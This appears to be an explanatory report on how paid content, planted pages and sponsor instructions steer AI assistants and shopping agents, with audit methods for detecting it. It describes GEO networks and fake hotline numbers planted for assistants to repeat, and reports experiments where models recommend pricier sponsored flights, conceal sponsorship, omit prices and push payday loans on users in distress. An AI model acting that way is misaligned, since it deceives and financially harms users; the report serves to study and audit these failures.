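Much of the advice in GEO research would improve any web page. If an accounting vendor adds its prices, links to its documentation and explains how its stock valuation works, the joiner gets a better answer. But neither she nor the assistant can tell from the style alone whether the numbers are real.

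The two practices differ in whether the evidence exists. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), a GEO study, uses rewriting prompts that forbid invented quotations, made-up sources and numbers that nobody can verify. Beijing Youth Daily reported abuses that relied on invented evidence, including fake coffee-machine reviews and a nonexistent expert presented as a doctor at a top hospital.

Rankings are harder to judge because they may contain no false statements. A list of the "top ten" liver tablets is misleading if the company in first place paid for the list and nobody compared the other nine. Readers take the list for an independent judgment, and an assistant that summarizes it in effect presents it as one. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies Chinese rules under which an unlabeled paid article is covert advertising even if it is accurate.

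Some writing also seems aimed more at the AI assistant than at the reader. Tang and colleagues studied paid articles whose titles copied the wording of likely questions and included the current year. Among the ranking pages that assistants cited, 42% of those linked to the paid network repeated a brand name in the last paragraph, compared with 16% of the others. These features justify a closer look, though an honest buyer's guide may have them too. *GEO-Flag* (2026) offers a benchmark of 3,200 pieces of web content for training and testing programs that recognize optimized pages, but whether a page is optimized doesn't show whether its claims are true.

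### Paid rankings and false phone numbers

In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a generative engine optimization (GEO) service that, within days, got major assistants to recommend a fictitious smart wristband as the best in its category. The program did not show how common the method was.

Tang and colleagues measured one such operation. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a vendor, then used client names found on the accounts that published the articles to trace other accounts, reaching 3,755 on three Chinese platforms. The 1,985 accounts they analyzed had published an estimated 466,357 paid articles, mostly for ordinary products such as skincare and supplements. On the video platform Bilibili, the median account had nine followers, so the articles could not have depended much on regular readers.

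The researchers then asked nine Chinese and American assistants buyers' questions like those the articles answered. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages came from the network. The low figure counts only pages by known accounts, while the high one includes any page that names a client, even genuine coverage. In a second set of questions, clients appeared in 52% of answers, and the leading brands in their categories appeared in 68%.

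The number of articles a client bought had no relation to how often it appeared in answers. Clients appeared in at least 79% of answers in some categories and at most 17% in others, and the researchers could not say why. In the first set, assistants named a client in 59% of answers when a cited page mentioned it and 15% when none did. The cited pages may not have caused this difference, since some clients were well known for other reasons. The results suggest that buyers of these services get less than vendors promise, but users still receive answers based partly on unlabeled advertising.

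Assistants did better on questions about reputation. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice firm was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned its regulatory penalty, even though the network had published articles defending its clients.

A false phone number can do more immediate harm than a bad ranking. The fraudster publishes a number as a company's support line on a site that assistants read, then waits for someone to ask an assistant how to reach the company. The victim makes the call, so the usual advice about suspicious incoming calls doesn't help. In August 2025 the Washington Post reported on a man who found a cruise line's supposed service number in Google's AI Overview, called it and gave his card details to a fraudster. While mapping the paid network, Tang and colleagues found a separate group of accounts whose titles mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines. The same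 approach works for links. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры взломали ИИ-поиск*, reports a GEO method that doubles the chance of a phishing page getting into ChatGPT's answers.

Nobody seems to have published how often search answers give false phone numbers. Users can easily check a number against the one on a bill, a bank card or the company's own site, reached by typing in its address. Searching for the number isn't enough, because a fraudster can post it in many places. An operator can check for the user by showing a company's contact details only when they match the company's own site.

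### The dispute over the Pravda network

Planted content can also serve political aims. Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The audit used 15 false stories, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, concluded that the network was writing for chatbots rather than people, a practice others call "LLM grooming".

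Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported a much lower figure in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each in two cities, and only 21 of 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Another measure, how often an answer cited a Pravda site, depended heavily on the type of question:

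| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known false claims that major outlets had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Questions taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure claims found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

An auditor would have reported 0% by asking only about well-known claims and 12.5% by asking only about obscure ones. Neither figure shows how often ordinary users see Pravda material, because outsiders don't know how often people ask such questions.

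Question choice explains at most part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Even if all 21 supporting answers came from the five NewsGuard questions, the rate on those questions would be only 13%. Counting rules probably explain some of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation, and say it published neither its full question set nor its coding rules. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, and results varied between chatbots. In the later study, almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, while Gemini supported false claims most often.

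The two sides also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would show up across all types of question, whereas Pravda sites appeared only where reputable outlets had written little. This is good evidence that the network had not changed what the models learned in training, but weaker evidence against deliberate planting of content for web searches to find. Such planting should work best where reputable coverage is thin, as Guerra and colleagues later showed with invented claims. Lawfare, a security-policy publication, treats data voids and deliberate grooming as separate problems that can coexist.

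The citations can still do harm despite the low rate. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda sites without supporting the false claim, a third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. The material can also reach assistants through better-regarded sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Pravda sites among Wikipedia's references. Newer models have replaced most of those tested in 2025, so neither headline rate describes today's assistants.

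### Testing an answer by removing a source

A citation shows that a page was available to the model but not that it changed the answer. To find that out, an auditor can withhold the page and ask again. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as this kind of difference:

influence = P(*x* | do(*π*), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*)

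Here *x* is the product, *u* the user's preferences and *c* the situation, including the question. The first term is the probability that the assistant recommends the product when someone has intervened (*π*), for example by planting a page. The second is the probability when nobody has. An auditor can estimate both as follows:

1. Write the questions before looking at any answers. Include broad questions, narrow ones and some that copy the wording of suspicious pages, and report each type separately. Choose a rival product for comparison at the same time.
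2. Ask each question about 20 times, in new conversations with memory off.
3. Save every answer and its sources. For the suspect page, record whether the answer cites it, uses its content without a link, only lists it, or ignores it. Note any warning as well.
4. Group the sources by origin. Shared passages, near-identical titles and accounts that post for the same clients all suggest a common author.
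5. Give the model the same saved pages without the suspect one, and repeat the questions as many times as before. Then put a neutral page of similar length in its place, in case the answer changed only because the model had less to read.
6. Compare how often each version recommends the product.

Suppose an assistant recommends one accounting package in 14 of 20 runs when it has all the sources, and in 5 of 20 when one comparison page is removed. The page's estimated effect is 45 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 28 points either way. With only five runs of each version, a similar difference could easily be due to chance.

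If withholding a page doesn't change the answer, the page may still have influenced it, because copies may remain among the sources. Tang and colleagues found that 49% of the Bilibili articles that reappeared under the same title on Baidu's publishing platform did so within an hour. The auditor should therefore also withhold the whole group of related pages. A large change in the answer is a reason to investigate the withheld page, starting with who wrote it, who paid for it and whether its claims are true. It doesn't prove manipulation, because honest pages affect answers too.

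An operator that controls its own search step can run this test directly. An outsider can save the cited pages, turn off web search and supply the pages as documents, but this doesn't test how the assistant chose them, and it leaves out any pages the assistant read but didn't cite. Deleting a page from the live web is a poor substitute, because assistants can keep citing it. Some were still citing Liu and colleagues' test articles four days after the articles were deleted.

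Instead of running 40 trials to choose a package, the joiner can open the linked pages, check whether the vendor or an unknown account wrote them, and look for repeated sentences. If every source for a claim leads back to the same author, they count as a single source.

### Displaying sources, spreading them and ranking them down

Showing sources helps only if people can see and judge them. *Google preannounces a December core update as AI Overview links slide down* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share of Google's AI Overviews with a first link in the opening third of the text fell from 76.8% to 51.8% in two months in late 2026. Better placement would not be enough, because one client may have paid for all the sources that an assistant quotes faithfully. A more useful display would show who published each page and when, and how many of the sources are independent. Alyukov and colleagues also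 suggest a warning when a search finds little reliable material. Nobody has tested whether users would act on these details or warnings.

A diversity requirement would limit how much of an answer can rest on one site. Liu and colleagues warn that this could worsen answers to narrow questions that only a specialist site covers. A per-site limit also doesn't catch a network that copies its articles across many sites, so Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants treat pages from one coordinated group as a single source. In a data void there may be no second source, and the assistant should then say so or decline to recommend anything.

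Ranking penalties lower suspect pages in search results or remove them. By June 2026, Google's spam policies covered attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to Southern's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (2026). *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes a gentler version, in which the model sorts search results before writing and uses doubtful ones only when it has nothing better. Penalizing new or little-known sites should stop the easiest attacks, since the least visible pages in Guerra and colleagues' experiment never got through. However, it doesn't stop manipulative comments on popular forums. Blocking all user-written pages such as these stopped the attack by Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech but made the resulting reports worse.

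Penalties based on style are easy to evade. The share of the paid network's main Bilibili articles with ranking titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% by September 2026, after the consumer broadcast used ranked lists as its example, while titles phrased as buyers' questions became more common. The accounts kept publishing, so Tang and colleagues advise platforms to screen for accounts that promote several unrelated clients, reuse each other's titles and post about the same client on the same day.

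## Checking shopping agents and the paid results their tools return

The joiner can check a search answer by opening its sources. But if she tells an agent to order a moisture meter for under £60, she may see only a product name, a price and a delivery date. Nothing on her screen shows which other listings the agent found and read in the shop, or why it rejected them.

Shops and sellers therefore now have to persuade the model, rather than the joiner, with their badges and slogans, and the model may respond to them differently. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift for recommender systems, the programs that rank products, songs or articles.

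Models also have preferences that nobody paid for. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same 3,600 choices between real New York hotels. GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, and the small model Phi-4 Mini booked rooms at an average of $393. Of the 23 models whose choices depended on the hotels' features, seven preferred each of the five large chains to a similar independent hotel, even after allowing for neighborhood. So an agent's choice of a chain hotel is not by itself evidence that the chain influenced it. An auditor has to change the listings and see whether the choice changes too, as with a search source.

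### How badges, position and wording move a choice

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested shopping agents in a mock shop. An agent saw a page of eight products, in two rows of four, and chose one for a typical shopper. The researchers took listings from Amazon in eight categories, such as toothpaste and office lamps, and made 500 versions of each page, shuffling the positions and randomly varying the prices, ratings, review counts and tags. Because they assigned the tags at random, they could measure a tag's own effect on the agent's choice.

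Their statistical model gives each product a score *U*, which adds up the effects of its position, tags, price and reviews. The probability that the agent picks product *j* is then

P(*j*) = exp(*U<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ exp(*U<sub>k</sub>*)

where the sum covers all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, a "Sponsored" tag changed the score by −0.135, which multiplies the odds by about 0.87. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the tag lowers its chance to 8.9%. The table shows what other changes do to the same product.

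| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| The same move with a "Sponsored" tag | 25% | 20% | 11% |

The last two rows apply the published coefficients in the same way. They show why the small penalty for sponsored tags doesn't protect the user much. An advertiser usually buys the tag and a better position together, and for two of the three models the position helped the product far more than the tag hurt it.

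The shop's own badge had the largest effect on Gemini. For Claude, it was worth as much as a 92% price difference, so a seller with the badge could nearly double its price and keep its share of sales. A shop could give such a badge to its own products without selling any advertising. Qiu and Mei distinguish this self-preference from paid advertising because it calls for antitrust enforcement instead of disclosure.

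Sellers can also reword their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing features. On average, this raised the product's share of purchases by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but a quarter produced large gains, including 23.6 points for a phone cover.

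Telling the agent to ignore position barely helped. Replacing the web page with a plain ranked list of product data, which is closer to what an agent receives from a tool, didn't help either. One update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so an operator can't rely on test results from before an update.

Other features of a page may also matter. Cherep (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, tested leading models on preselected options, suggestions and highlighted information. In a simulation by Affonso (2026), shops learned to exploit agents' biases through rankings, while sellers learned to exploit them through descriptions. Without colluding, they did more than twice the harm to consumers that the two strategies would have done independently. The shop's ranking put products where agents favored them, and the seller's wording made agents more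 likely to buy them.

### Whether stronger models resist list position

The mock shop tested models from 2025, and later results on position are mixed. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on human shoppers. Agents inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank reduced the chance of inspection less for agents than for people. But agents, unlike people, were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the results. Position affected the agents' final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering.

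Kireyev's hotel test also suggests that weak models are the most biased toward the first result. Five small models picked the first hotel in 88% to 100% of cases, whatever the hotels were like, so anyone who controlled the order of the list could usually decide which hotel they booked.

More capable models can still buy the wrong product when a shop sells its best positions. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents in a simulated shop with labeled sponsored slots near the top of the results. GPT-5.6-Sol-low bought the best product every time without the slots and 63.3% of the time with them. When the researchers moved a worse product into a sponsored slot, the agent bought it in 48 of 60 attempts, up from 0 of 60. The "low" in the model's name suggests a low reasoning setting, which would fit Wadi and Ma's result. Such settings are cheaper and faster, so companies have a reason to use them.

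### Praise in tool descriptions

An agent may also choose which tool to use, often from a public registry where each tool's maker writes the description. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested whether empty praise in these descriptions affects the choice. Two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, received a request and two tool listings and had to call one of the tools. Wang fixed the analysis in advance, ran every trial with the listings in both orders, and checked that none of the praise contained numbers or named a capability.

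Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of calls by 44 percentage points on nano and 43 on mini. Phrases such as "world-class" worked about as well as a verifiable specification. When the two listings were identical, both models called the first one about 86% of the time.

Praise led both models to choose tools with numerical limits that were too low. Nano chose such a tool in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. In the worst case, nano needed a tool for a 300 MB file and chose one that accepted at most 5 MB in 80% of trials where the listing praised it. Praise never led either model to choose a tool that didn't cover the required region or language.

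In an exploratory experiment with five models, a "Sponsored" label cut the promoted tool's share of selections by 26 to 34 percentage points on four models and hardly at all on DeepSeek-V3. A system-prompt warning that some tools were commercial partners changed the behavior of only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the listings worked more reliably. When Wang put the tools' limits in separate data fields and removed the sales text, nano chose the capable tool in 88% of trials, up from 49%.

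Tool makers are unlikely to drop the praise on their own, for the same reason that sellers keep optimizing web pages. On nano, a praised tool gets 96% of the calls when its rival has no praise and half when the rival is praised too. Wang therefore recommends that registries keep sales text away from agents, show each tool's limits as data fields and randomize the order of listings. Someone would also have to verify the fields, since a maker can easily enter a false limit.

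### Testing an agent's choices

An operator can adapt these experiments to its own agent:

1. Save a set of real listings and write down the user's requirements. Include some sets with only one acceptable product and others where several would do.
2. Show the agent pairs of products in both orders and count how often it picks the first. A rate of 50% means that order has no overall effect.
3. Change one thing at a time, such as a tag, a badge or a sentence of praise, and repeat the test.
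4. Move a worse product into a sponsored slot and count how often the agent buys it.
5. Use the reasoning setting that customers will get, and run the tests again after every model update.

Kireyev excluded models only if they picked the first hotel more than 85% or less than 15% of the time. That threshold is too lenient for approving a shopping agent. An agent that picks the first product 80% of the time would pass, but if each pair of products is shown in both orders, it must have changed its choice with the order in at least 60% of the pairs.

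If the order of listings has a large effect on the model's choice, the operator can shuffle the listings before the model reads them. The operator should remove irrelevant products first, because shuffling discards some useful information in the shop's ranking about which products match the request.

The joiner can do a smaller version of this check by giving the agent firm requirements, asking for the two best products it rejected, and then sorting the shop's listings by price and looking through them herself. Allouah and colleagues found that an instruction to prioritize price made agents more sensitive to price and less influenced by the shop's badge.

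### How many tools return advertisements

These experiments used advertisements that researchers had written or placed. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for real ones in November 2026 by studying MCP servers, the programs through which outside services offer tools to agents.

No complete list of these servers exists, so the researchers looked for traces of them in directories, software registries, security certificates and settings files on GitHub. They also searched the documentation of 173 advertising networks that target agents or AI chats. This produced 332,130 endpoints, the web addresses where servers take requests. The researchers sent each one a standard opening message, and 101,363 replied and listed what they offered without requiring a login.

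The researchers then looked for signs of advertising in the servers' descriptions and in the results their tools returned. They called only tools that appeared to read information without changing anything, using questions a language model had written for each tool. Of the 355,460 tools they called, 214,186 returned a usable result. They did not open any of the links because a click could have cost an advertiser money.

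Keywords and link patterns flagged possible advertisements, and language models checked a sample of servers against written rules. An item counted as advertising only if it showed evidence of a paid relationship, such as a sponsored marker or an affiliate code, which earns whoever shared the link a commission. Two model coders confirmed advertising in the descriptions of 495 servers and in the results of 226. Because 142 servers were in both groups, the total was 579, or 0.57% of the open endpoints. Of the 122,656 software packages that people install on their own computers, 52 had confirmed advertising.

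These counts are minimums because another 159,724 endpoints required credentials and the two largest directories blocked automated collection. The researchers also asked most tools only one question from one location, so they would have missed advertisements shown for other questions or in other countries. The double check covered only part of the sample. The researchers estimate that 496 servers return advertisements, more than twice the 226 they confirmed.

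The percentage doesn't show how often users encounter advertising, because it counts a busy shopping service and an abandoned hobby project equally.

### Who places them and what they disclose

Server owners placed the advertisements themselves on about half of the 226 servers. After removing duplicates, the researchers traced 54% of the advertisements to server owners and 4% to other services or third-party content. They could not tell who placed the remaining 42%. Owners are the easiest to identify, so these figures may understate the share placed by advertising networks.

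Most of the owners' advertisements were unlabeled affiliate links. One server, wem3.ai, sends clicks through its own site to an affiliate network and earns a commission on what may be ordinary search results. A commission gives the owner a reason to favor products that earn one, but it doesn't prove that the owner changed the ranking.

Many tools chose advertisements to fit the question. The researchers sent 171 tools repeated and varied questions and compared the sets of advertisements they returned. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of advertisements in both divided by the number in either. Repeating a question gave an average overlap of 0.94. Changing the topic lowered the overlap by 0.42, and changing only the purpose, for example by asking to buy something instead of just naming it, lowered it by 0.40. An auditor who asks only general questions may therefore miss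 advertisements that a buyer would get.

The tools did not adapt their disclosure in the same way. The researchers checked 6,499 advertisements for five elements drawn from EU and US disclosure rules:

| What the tool result disclosed | Share of advertisements |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's identity | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| An explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
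| The reason for showing this item | 5.5% |
| None of the five | 42.2% |

The addresses of 64.9% of the links did not show where they led, mostly because the links went through a redirect on the server owner's own site. EasyList, a list that browser ad blockers use, matched only 4.5% of the links. Blocking the rest by site would often have also blocked ordinary content from the same server or shop.

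### Where a label can disappear

Suppose the joiner's agent uses a shopping tool whose owner earns a commission on a £54 moisture meter. The information that the result is paid can disappear at several points:

1. **The server prepares the result.** The owner puts the meter first and may label it, mention commissions only in the tool's general description, or disclose nothing.
2. **The assistant's software receives the result.** If "[Sponsored]" is just a word in a block of text, the software may not be able to tell which product it belongs to.
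3. **The model writes the answer.** It may recommend the meter as the best match and leave out the label or reword it.
4. **The joiner follows the link, or the agent places the order.** A redirect hides the shop's name until she arrives. If the agent orders for her, she may never see the shop's page or any notice on it.

Nobody seems to have measured how often models drop real labels when they write their answers. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest replaying their collected tool results through assistants to find out. They also cite controlled tests in which models told to favor a sponsor concealed the sponsorship.

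### Labeling each paid item separately

Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding a standard annotation to each paid item in an MCP result. The annotation would contain a sponsored flag, the advertiser's name, the reason for showing the item, the commercial relationship and the link's real destination. The assistant's software would read these fields directly and display them beside the product, regardless of what the model wrote. In the moisture-meter case, the joiner would see that the tool's owner earns a commission, even if the answer didn't mention it.

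The researchers want the annotation in MCP itself because server owners place so many of the advertisements that a rule adopted only by advertising networks would miss most of them. Advertisements that already used separate data fields disclosed an average of 3.0 of the five elements, compared with 1.2 for those with a marker in the text. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since the researchers counted a separate field as both a label and a separation from unpaid results.

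The software would still have to match a product named in the answer to the right item in the tool result. When the agent buys without showing a list, the annotation would have to appear in the approval request, before the joiner pays.

The annotation also depends on the server declaring paid items honestly. Software can catch some false declarations, such as when the server marks an item as unpaid even though its link contains an affiliate code. But a payment for a higher ranking may leave no trace in the link, and a redirect can hide both the affiliate code and the destination. So a missing flag doesn't show that an item is unpaid.

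Server owners also have a reason to leave the flag out, because agents tend to choose labeled items less often. Pouryousef and colleagues note that Wadi and Ma, in another 2026 paper, found that this effect weakens when the system prompt describes the agent as working for a booking platform. An assistant could show the flag to the user but hide it from the model, which would give owners less reason to omit it. But the user would then have to discount the advertisement herself, because the model no longer could.

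## Testing whether a model favours a sponsor over the user

A shop can sway an agent through its listings, but an operator can do so more directly by adding a line to the system prompt that asks the assistant to favor a partner. The user doesn't see that line, and the answer may contain nothing false, so reading the answer won't reveal whether the line changed it. A tester has to ask the same question with and without the line and compare how often the assistant recommends the partner's product.

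Qiu and Mei's formula for the effect of a planted page also works for a sponsorship line, or cue:

steering = P(*x* | do(cue), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(no cue), *u*, *c*)

As before, *x* is the product, *u* the user's preferences and *c* the situation. The "do" means the tester sets the cue herself. If she instead compared one company's assistant that has the cue with another company's that doesn't, she couldn't separate the cue's effect from the effects of every other difference between them.

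Suppose a software marketplace tells its assistant to favor one accounting package. The assistant recommends the package in 47 of 100 conversations with the cue and in 12 of 100 without it, a difference of 35 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 / 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 points either way.

The package suits some customers, so the 12 recommendations made without the cue serve as a baseline. A tester who saw only the 47 made with the cue would attribute all of them to the sponsor's influence. If the cue never stops the assistant from recommending the package when it otherwise would, the cue caused about 35 of the 47.

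A cue's effect in percentage points also depends on the alternatives, since a cue that decides between two similar packages may do nothing for a bad one. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) therefore measures a cue in money, by varying the price until the model is equally likely to choose either package. If the favored package can cost £8 a month more than an equivalent rival and still get half the recommendations, the cue is worth £8 a month. But changing the price can also change what the model assumes about details it wasn't given.

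### Four tiers of influence

Counting recommendations works when a sponsor wants the assistant to name its product. Qiu and Mei describe four tiers of commercial influence, each harder to detect than the one before:

| Tier | What the sponsor changes | Example for the joiner | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Product mentions | Which product the answer names | The assistant recommends the sponsor's package | Count recommendations with and without the cue |
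| 2. Content framing | Which category or point of view the answer favors | It presents monthly subscriptions as the normal choice for a small firm | Compare whole answers, including what they leave out |
| 3. Behavioral redirection | What the user or agent does next | It offers to book a demonstration, or checks prices with one service and not another | Trace later actions back to the suggestion |
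| 4. Preference shaping | What the user wants over the long term | After months of advice, she thinks of the sponsor's features as essential | Follow users over many conversations |

In the second tier, the sponsor can gain even if the assistant compares individual products fairly. Qiu and Mei express this by splitting the probability of a recommendation across the possible categories, *X*:

P(*x* | *u*, *c*) = Σ P(*x* | *X*, *u*, *c*) × P(*X* | *u*, *c*)

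Suppose the sponsor's package gets half of all recommendations for subscription software and none for software sold outright. If the assistant favors subscriptions 40% of the time, the package gets 20% of all recommendations. A cue that makes the assistant favor subscriptions 70% of the time raises the package's share to 35%, even though the cue doesn't mention the package. The third and fourth tiers have the same form, with the user's next situation or her changed preferences replacing the category.

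Framing is hard to test because there may be no neutral answer to compare it with. Answers vary from run to run, and models have leanings of their own. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that Claude models had a small bias toward Anthropic, their developer, in several tasks, although newer models were generally less biased. The formula can't detect this kind of bias because the bias is present with or without the cue.

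*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) tested framing by changing only the message about a product. A small model told to maximize commission wrote sales messages for travel packages. A second model, playing the traveler, read either the sales message or a plain statement of the facts and rated the package for fit, trust, risk and urgency. A fixed rule then turned the ratings into a decision.

The sales messages raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points over the plain version across 143 pairs. Liu chose pairs in which the traveler was close to undecided, so the effect across all travelers would probably be smaller. The plain version also stated the commission rate, so the gap reflects both sales language and disclosure. With a different model as the traveler, the gap was 3.5 points and could have been due to chance, though a larger follow-up found a similar, statistically significant effect.

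### The flight-booking experiments

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on conflicts between a sponsor and a user. They identified seven kinds of conflict, drawing on US advertising rules and the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, such as being truthful and relevant.

| Conflict | Reply that favors the sponsor | What the models did |
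|---|---|---|
| Two products are equally good, but the sponsored one costs more | Recommends the sponsored product | 18 of 23 models did this more than half the time |
| The user asks to buy from another company | Brings up the sponsor anyway | GPT-5.1 did this in 93% to 94% of trials with reasoning and 81% to 83% without |
| The user wants information about both products | Lies about them or oversells the sponsored one | The researchers found no false facts, but Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favorably in 93% to 97% of the replies that mentioned it |
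| The user might be wary of a sponsored product | Doesn't mention the sponsorship | On average, 65% of replies that brought up the sponsored flight left this out |
| The sponsored product has a flaw | Hides the flaw, in this case a higher price | On average, 21% of those replies left out the price |
| The assistant can do the task itself | Also recommends a paid service | With math problems, GPT-5.1 never did this and Grok 4.1 Fast did it in 47% of replies |
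| The sponsored service is likely to harm the user | Recommends it | With payday loans, every model except Claude 4.5 Opus did this more than 60% of the time |

The paper gives two figures for GPT-5.1 in the second row. The 94% in the abstract is the rate for poorer users with reasoning on, and the 88% in the introduction is the average over all conditions.

The first five conflicts used a flight-booking site. The system prompt named three airlines, chosen at random, as sponsors and asked the assistant to favor them. The user needed to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The assistant could choose between two flights on similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $699. The paper describes the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but these ranges make it more than twice as expensive on average. The researchers ran 100 trials for each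 combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

When the assistant had to suggest one flight, Grok 4.1 Fast chose the sponsored one 83% of the time, Qwen-3 Next 70%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. These are averages, and a model's rate can vary widely between settings. With extended thinking, Claude 4.5 Opus never recommended the sponsored flight to wealthier users. Its average for those users was about 29%, which implies a rate of nearly 60% without extended thinking. A company that switches off extended thinking to save money could therefore get an assistant that behaves very differently from the one it tested.

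Wu and colleagues report no trials without the cue, so their recommendation rates don't show how much the cue steered the assistant. The rates are probably close to the steering effect in this case, because without the cue an assistant would have little reason to choose a flight at twice the price. For products that differ in quality as well as price, the recommendation rate alone would be a much weaker measure of steering.

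### How the user's wealth changes the recommendation

On average, models recommended the sponsored flight in 64.1% of trials with users who seemed wealthy and 48.6% with users who seemed poor. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 but only two for Claude 4.5 Opus. Reasoning widened the average gap, mainly by increasing sponsored recommendations to users who seemed wealthy.

Wealth may not explain the whole difference. The wealthier users, such as surgeons and lawyers, were traveling for a concert, a vacation or a retreat. The poorer users, who worked in warehouses or fast food, were dealing with a family emergency or an urgent problem at home. A model might avoid an expensive flight because the trip is urgent and unwelcome, whatever the user earns.

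A further experiment stated how much money the user had and what commission the site earned. Wu and colleagues fitted the results with

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (*c*<sub>n</sub> − *c*<sub>s</sub>) / *w* + γ × *r* × *c*<sub>s</sub>)

where *c*<sub>n</sub> and *c*<sub>s</sub> are the prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights, *w* is the user's money, *r* is the commission rate, and σ converts a score into a probability. A large β means that the model responds to what the extra cost means to this user, and a large γ means that it responds to the site's income. Most models responded to the user's cost, and fewer responded consistently to the commission.

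*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the user's money from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by 78 to 80 points. Most of that increase came between $500, which was too little to buy the sponsored ticket, and $5,000, which was enough. The model was therefore responding largely to whether the user could afford the ticket.

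When users could afford only the cheaper flight, models in the original study still recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time on average. When users couldn't afford either flight, the average was 32%, and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended the more expensive one to poorer users in 93% of trials.

Details that a user shares to get a better answer can lead the assistant to give her a worse one. For example, the joiner might mention a profitable year to explain her needs, and the assistant might then recommend a more expensive package that gives her no extra benefit.

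### Concealed sponsorship and payday loans

A user who knows that a recommendation is sponsored can discount it. In the trials where the user had asked to book with another airline, most replies that mentioned the sponsored flight didn't say it was sponsored. GPT-5.1 left this out of 81% to 99% of such replies. Claude 4.5 Opus left it out of 95% to 100%, even though it rarely or never described the sponsored flight more favorably. A model can therefore do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and a single score for "honesty about sponsors" would hide the difference.

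Wu and colleagues call this concealment, a word that implies intent, which the test can't establish. The cue included no instruction to hide or disclose the sponsorship. An operator could add an instruction to disclose it and see how far the rate falls.

The test with the highest stakes involved payday loans, which are small, short-term and very expensive. Users described problems such as not having enough money for rent due in a few days or for a brother's insulin. The system prompt named two payday lenders as sponsors, to be promoted only when the assistant believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of replies. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen-3 Next, run with little or no reasoning, suggested them every time.

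### A replication and three errors that nearly spoiled it

Maier and colleagues repeated all the experiments on ten open-weight models, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from the original study. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials. The rate ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten recommended it more often to wealthier users, although the difference was statistically significant for only three.

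The replication supports the general pattern better than any exact rate, because the two studies' numbers agree less closely than it suggests. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it compares its fitted starting value, α, of 0.81 with the original 0.86. But the original value is a probability, since models that never recommended the sponsor have a value of 0, while the new one is a score that the logistic function σ converts to a probability of 69%. The gap is therefore 17 percentage points, not five, and differences in the amounts of money tested may account for some of it.

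Maier and colleagues first wrote their test from the published description and got results that looked plausible but were badly wrong. They traced the problem to three errors:

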